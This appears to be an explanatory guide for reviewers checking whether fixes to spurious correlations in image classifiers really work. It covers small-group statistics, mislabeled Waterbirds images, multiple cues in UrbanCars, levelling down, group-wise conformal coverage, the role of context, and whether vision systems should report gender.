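After reweighting the training images or making new ones, a developer usually reports that worst-group accuracy went up. That accuracy may be measured on only a few dozen images, some of them mislabeled, and the model may have replaced one spurious cue with another. A reviewer can catch most of these problems by asking for some extra results, each reported for the model before and after the fix.

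### Enough images in the smallest group

Worst-group accuracy comes from one group, often the smallest. If a model gets a share p of that group's n test images right, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a classifier is 90% accurate on 50 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 points either way, or 82% to 98%. This uses the normal approximation, which is unreliable this close to 100%. Wilson's more careful formula gives 79% to 96%. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way takes about 860 images.

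A comparison between the old model and the new one depends on even fewer images, only those on which the two disagree. Suppose the new model corrects five of the old model's errors on the 50 images but makes three new ones. Accuracy rises by 4 points, but if the two models were equally accurate, the new one would still be right on at least five of the eight images 36% of the time by chance.

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of four groups and each group has 50 test images, its measured worst-group accuracy will average between 85% and 86%.

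These intervals account for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports three complete runs of the same fix on UrbanCars, a dataset of car pictures, with worst-group accuracy ranging from 64.8% to 76.8%. A reviewer should therefore ask for several runs, and also for a test set that wasn't used to choose the model.

A group can also be large enough but too uniform. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, rearranged CelebA so that none of the blond men in the training images wore glasses and all of those in the test images did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the usual split, a drop that a high score for blond men in general wouldn't have revealed.

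### Correct labels, including those of edited images

If 5 of a group's 50 test images have the wrong label, a perfect classifier scores 90%, and a model can only score higher by repeating the labelling mistakes. The Waterbirds dataset had wrong labels for years. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found that some of the dataset's background landscapes already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They also found landbirds labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names. The species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still has the Eastern Towhee, a landbird, under "water".

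After Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected both faults, standard training reached 80.8% accuracy on the worst group. They compare this with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. The corrected labels probably explain only part of the rise, since other teams reached up to 75% on the uncorrected images with their own training settings. Jo and colleagues made a closer comparison by using group DRO both before and after they corrected the labels of three species. Worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%.

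The wrong labels had also made a version of Waterbirds that was meant to be harder look easier. In that version, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing, yet Group DRO scored 91.7% on it, more than on the ordinary version. Correcting the ordinary version's labels made the other version the harder of the two, as intended. An unexpectedly high score on a harder test is a good reason to look at the images.

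Edited training images need the same inspection, because an edit that changes the object but not the label makes the label wrong. Alavi tested this on Waterbirds pictures with a second cue, a watermark that matched the label 90% of the time. Swapping only the backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%. When 5% of the edited pictures also showed the wrong kind of bird, that accuracy fell to 63.4%, and the network relied much less on the bird.

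Edits can also leave the cue in place. With an automatic image editor, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check actually changed the background from land to water or the reverse. A person can catch both faults by looking through 50 edited pictures of each type.

### Other cues

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a model's reliance on one cue can make it rely more on another. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car onto a background and adding an object beside it. The label is "urban" for cars such as sedans and "country" for cars such as trucks. In the training images, the background matches the label 95% of the time (such as an alley behind a sedan), and so does the object (such as a cow beside a truck). Both cues conflict with the label in only 0.25% of the images.

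The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls below the average when one or both cues are unusual. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
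| Group DRO, only backgrounds labelled | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, only objects labelled | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When group DRO was given labels for the background only, it nearly removed the reliance on backgrounds but more than doubled the drop in accuracy on images with unusual objects. Worst-group accuracy would not have revealed this, because accuracy on images where both cues were unusual rose from about 28% to 40%. Last Layer Ensemble, the study's own remedy, trains a separate last layer for each cue on images with that cue altered, then combines the layers' outputs. It did well on both cues, but the developer has to know in advance which kinds of cue to alter.

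Alavi explains the pattern with a simple linear model. Each feature has a strength s, and a fix removes some of the cues. For the cues that remain, the model adds up

M = s_core + Σ s (cues that match the label) − Σ s (cues that don't)

and classifies the image correctly if M is above zero. Suppose the car has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 4. A car with the usual background but an unusual object gets 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, which is correct. After a fix removes the background, it gets 2 − 4 = −2, which is wrong. The background had been making up for the misleading object. For a car with both cues unusual, M rises from −5 to −2, so the worst case improves even as another group starts to fail.

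In the Waterbirds pictures with watermarks, removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds where only the watermark was unusual, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing both cues raised it to 98.2%. A loss this small relative to the gain is no reason to reject a fix, but reviewers need the accuracy of every group to judge it.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, so the watermark does affect its predictions. They also report that training on altered textures or backgrounds increased reliance on the watermark, since adding it then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But ImageNet has only 50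 test pictures of each class, so the 6-point difference amounts to three pictures. Across all classes, the drop in accuracy caused by the watermark hardly changed.

### Levelling down

A developer can narrow the gap between two groups by making the model worse for both. If accuracy falls from 95% to 82% for men and from 85% to 80% for women, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2. The Equalizer also labeled men correctly less often, but it improved results for women.

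*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared existing fairness methods on 13 face attributes in CelebA, with women and men as the groups. The methods, which included oversampling, adversarial removal and penalties for unequal error rates, narrowed the gap in true positive rates. But they lowered accuracy for both groups, and more for the group that had been better off.

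A large network can memorise its training images, so a rule that requires equal error rates in training has almost nothing to correct. The gap in error rates appears on new images, where the model generalises less well for one group. A method can still narrow the gap by adding noise, since a classifier that guesses at random treats both groups equally. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that when a developer selects a model by demanding equality and otherwise maximising accuracy, levelling down is often the best solution available.

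Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend similar faces with the same label into new training faces. With 10,000 real training images, accuracy for the worse-off gender rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, while the gap in true positive rates between genders grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A reviewer who looked only at the gap would have rejected a model that was slightly better for the worse-off gender.

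Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by the error rate of its worst group and collecting more data for that group. Their finding doesn't mean that every remedy narrows the gap between groups by lowering accuracy. Group DRO greatly improved results for blond men in CelebA. When Zietlow and colleagues also divided the images by both gender and attribute, a version of their method that generated extra faces for the weakest group raised that group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Someone has to decide whether that gain is worth the lower average.

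### Reliable uncertainty for each group

Some systems return a set of possible labels instead of one, designed to contain the correct label 90% of the time. The usual method, conformal prediction, gives each label a score, which is higher when the model assigns that label a lower probability. The developer uses a separate set of calibration images to find the threshold below which 90% of the correct labels' scores fall. For a new image, the system returns every label with a score below that threshold.

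The guarantee holds for all images together but not for each group. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, measured coverage, the share of images whose set includes the right label. With a classifier trained in the standard way on CLIP's output, coverage was 89% over all Waterbirds test images but 51% for the worst group, waterbirds on land. That group made up only 2.5% of the calibration images, so even with its coverage at 51%, total coverage reaches 90% if coverage of the other images is 91%.

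Using a separate threshold for each group raised the worst group's coverage from 51% to 85% without retraining. The study tried four encoders on Waterbirds and CelebA, with up to five training methods for each. The choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 points with one shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds.

Separate thresholds are designed to bring each group close to 90%, so the shared threshold's poor performance is the more informative result. A shortfall remains mostly because, as described above, the lowest of several noisy measurements comes out too low.

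Better coverage usually comes from larger sets. With two possible labels, a set that contains both is always right but gives the user no information. In the CLIP example, the worst group's average set grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels. Robust training can still help, because it tended to make the worst group's sets smaller once the thresholds were separate. A reviewer should therefore ask for both coverage and set size.

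The method also requires the cue's value for each new image. Using a predicted value usually worked almost as well as using the true one, but when the cue is gender, the system has to predict the gender of everyone pictured. Octadion and colleagues recommend such predictions only within an operator's own audit or where the operator already lawfully holds the information.

### When the setting should count

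Removing a cue can lower accuracy for everyone if the cue carries useful information. A small grey blur next to a keyboard is probably a computer mouse, but nobody could tell without the desk around it. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues point out that people use context this way too. Their paper lists results from Xiao and colleagues' cut-and-paste test, in which a ResNet-50's accuracy was about 90% with a background from the same class and 85.6% with no background. A suitable background therefore raised accuracy by about 4 points, though part of that difference may arise because the network never trained on objects without a background.

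Removing a cue can hurt even when the core features already contain everything needed. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with a tiny example. The correct answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the cue is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so y = 2 and s = 1. Training picks the smallest weights that fit:

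- Without the cue, it learns y = 2z₁ and ignores z₂, which it never saw change.
- With the cue, it learns y = z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

If α is between 0 and 4, the model with the cue is closer to the truth, because the cue supplies some of the missing information about z₂. Outside that range, the cue makes the model worse. The effect is largest for groups in which z₂ varies most, so removing the cue can help one group and hurt another.

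In Khani and Liang's experiments on images and text, removing a cue lowered average accuracy, but the effect on individual groups ranged from a 30% gain to a 7% loss. The models that kept the cue did much worse when the cue changed. Khani and Liang then used unlabelled data to train a model that ignored the cue but had about the same average accuracy as the models that kept it. A developer should therefore test a fix on images with usual, unusual and missing settings, and weight the results by how often each kind of image will occur in use.

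Accuracy is also the main argument for using context to describe people. In the invented snowboarder example, using the setting as well as appearance raised accuracy from 83% to 90%. For a distant figure in a thick jacket, the setting may be the only evidence. The setting is also proper evidence for some parts of a description, as when a stove and a pan help show that someone is cooking, whoever they are.

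A photo's setting can help a model identify the activity, but what it suggests about gender comes from other people photographed in similar settings. The more accurate snowboarder model made all its errors on women, and someone searching a photo collection for female snowboarders would find none. When a model calls a stapler a mouse, no person is misdescribed. A caption can also say "snowboarder" without guessing the gender and lose little information, whereas "object" is a poor substitute for "mouse". It therefore seems reasonable for a model to use the setting to identify the activity but not the gender, and to use a neutral word when the person's appearance doesn't make the gender clear. Covering the person in the test images checks this, because a model that follows the rule should then stop naming a gender.

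### Whether to report gender at all

In February 2020, Google told developers that its image-labelling service, Cloud Vision, would replace labels such as "man" and "woman" with "person". It said that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance and that it wanted to avoid unfair bias. The change eliminates gender-labelling errors, including for people whose gender doesn't match what a stranger would assume.

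Leaving out gender also removes information that some users want. A blind person going through family photographs may need more than "two people at a table", which omits details a sighted person would see at a glance. In 2022, Microsoft stopped offering gender as an attribute to general customers of its face-analysis service, but said it would keep using such features in Seeing AI, its app for blind people. An app like this could also use names and descriptions that the people in the photographs have supplied.

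Leaving out gender makes bias harder to audit, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the service's own labels to sort the pictures. If every caption uses "person", nobody can count how often the model calls women men, yet it may still describe women's and men's activities differently. But an audit doesn't require the product to show gender to its users. An auditor can bring test images of people who have stated their gender and compare the rest of the output. The operator can also look inside the model. In the eight combinations of encoder and dataset that Octadion and colleagues tested, a simple program recovered the cue, which was gender in CelebA, with an AUC of at least 0.945.

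Current vision-language models differ in when they mention gender. Most of those that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested left it out of plain descriptions but guessed it when asked. Neutral wording by default is therefore not evidence that a model has lost its gender associations. A reviewer should test the prompts that users will write, including those that ask for a gender.

The table lists the evidence to ask for.

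| Check | Evidence that passes |
|---|---|
| Enough images | The number of images and a 95% interval for every group, with results from several training runs |
| Correct labels | A second look at a sample from every group and at each type of edited image, with few errors |
| Other cues | Accuracy for every combination of label and known cues, with no large new drop |
| Levelling down | A lower error rate for the worst group than before the fix, with any losses for other groups stated |
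| Reliable uncertainty | Coverage near the target in every group, without sets that mostly contain every label |
| Use of context | Acceptable accuracy with usual, unusual and missing settings |
| Gender | Neutral wording when the person is covered, and similar descriptions of women and men doing the same thing |
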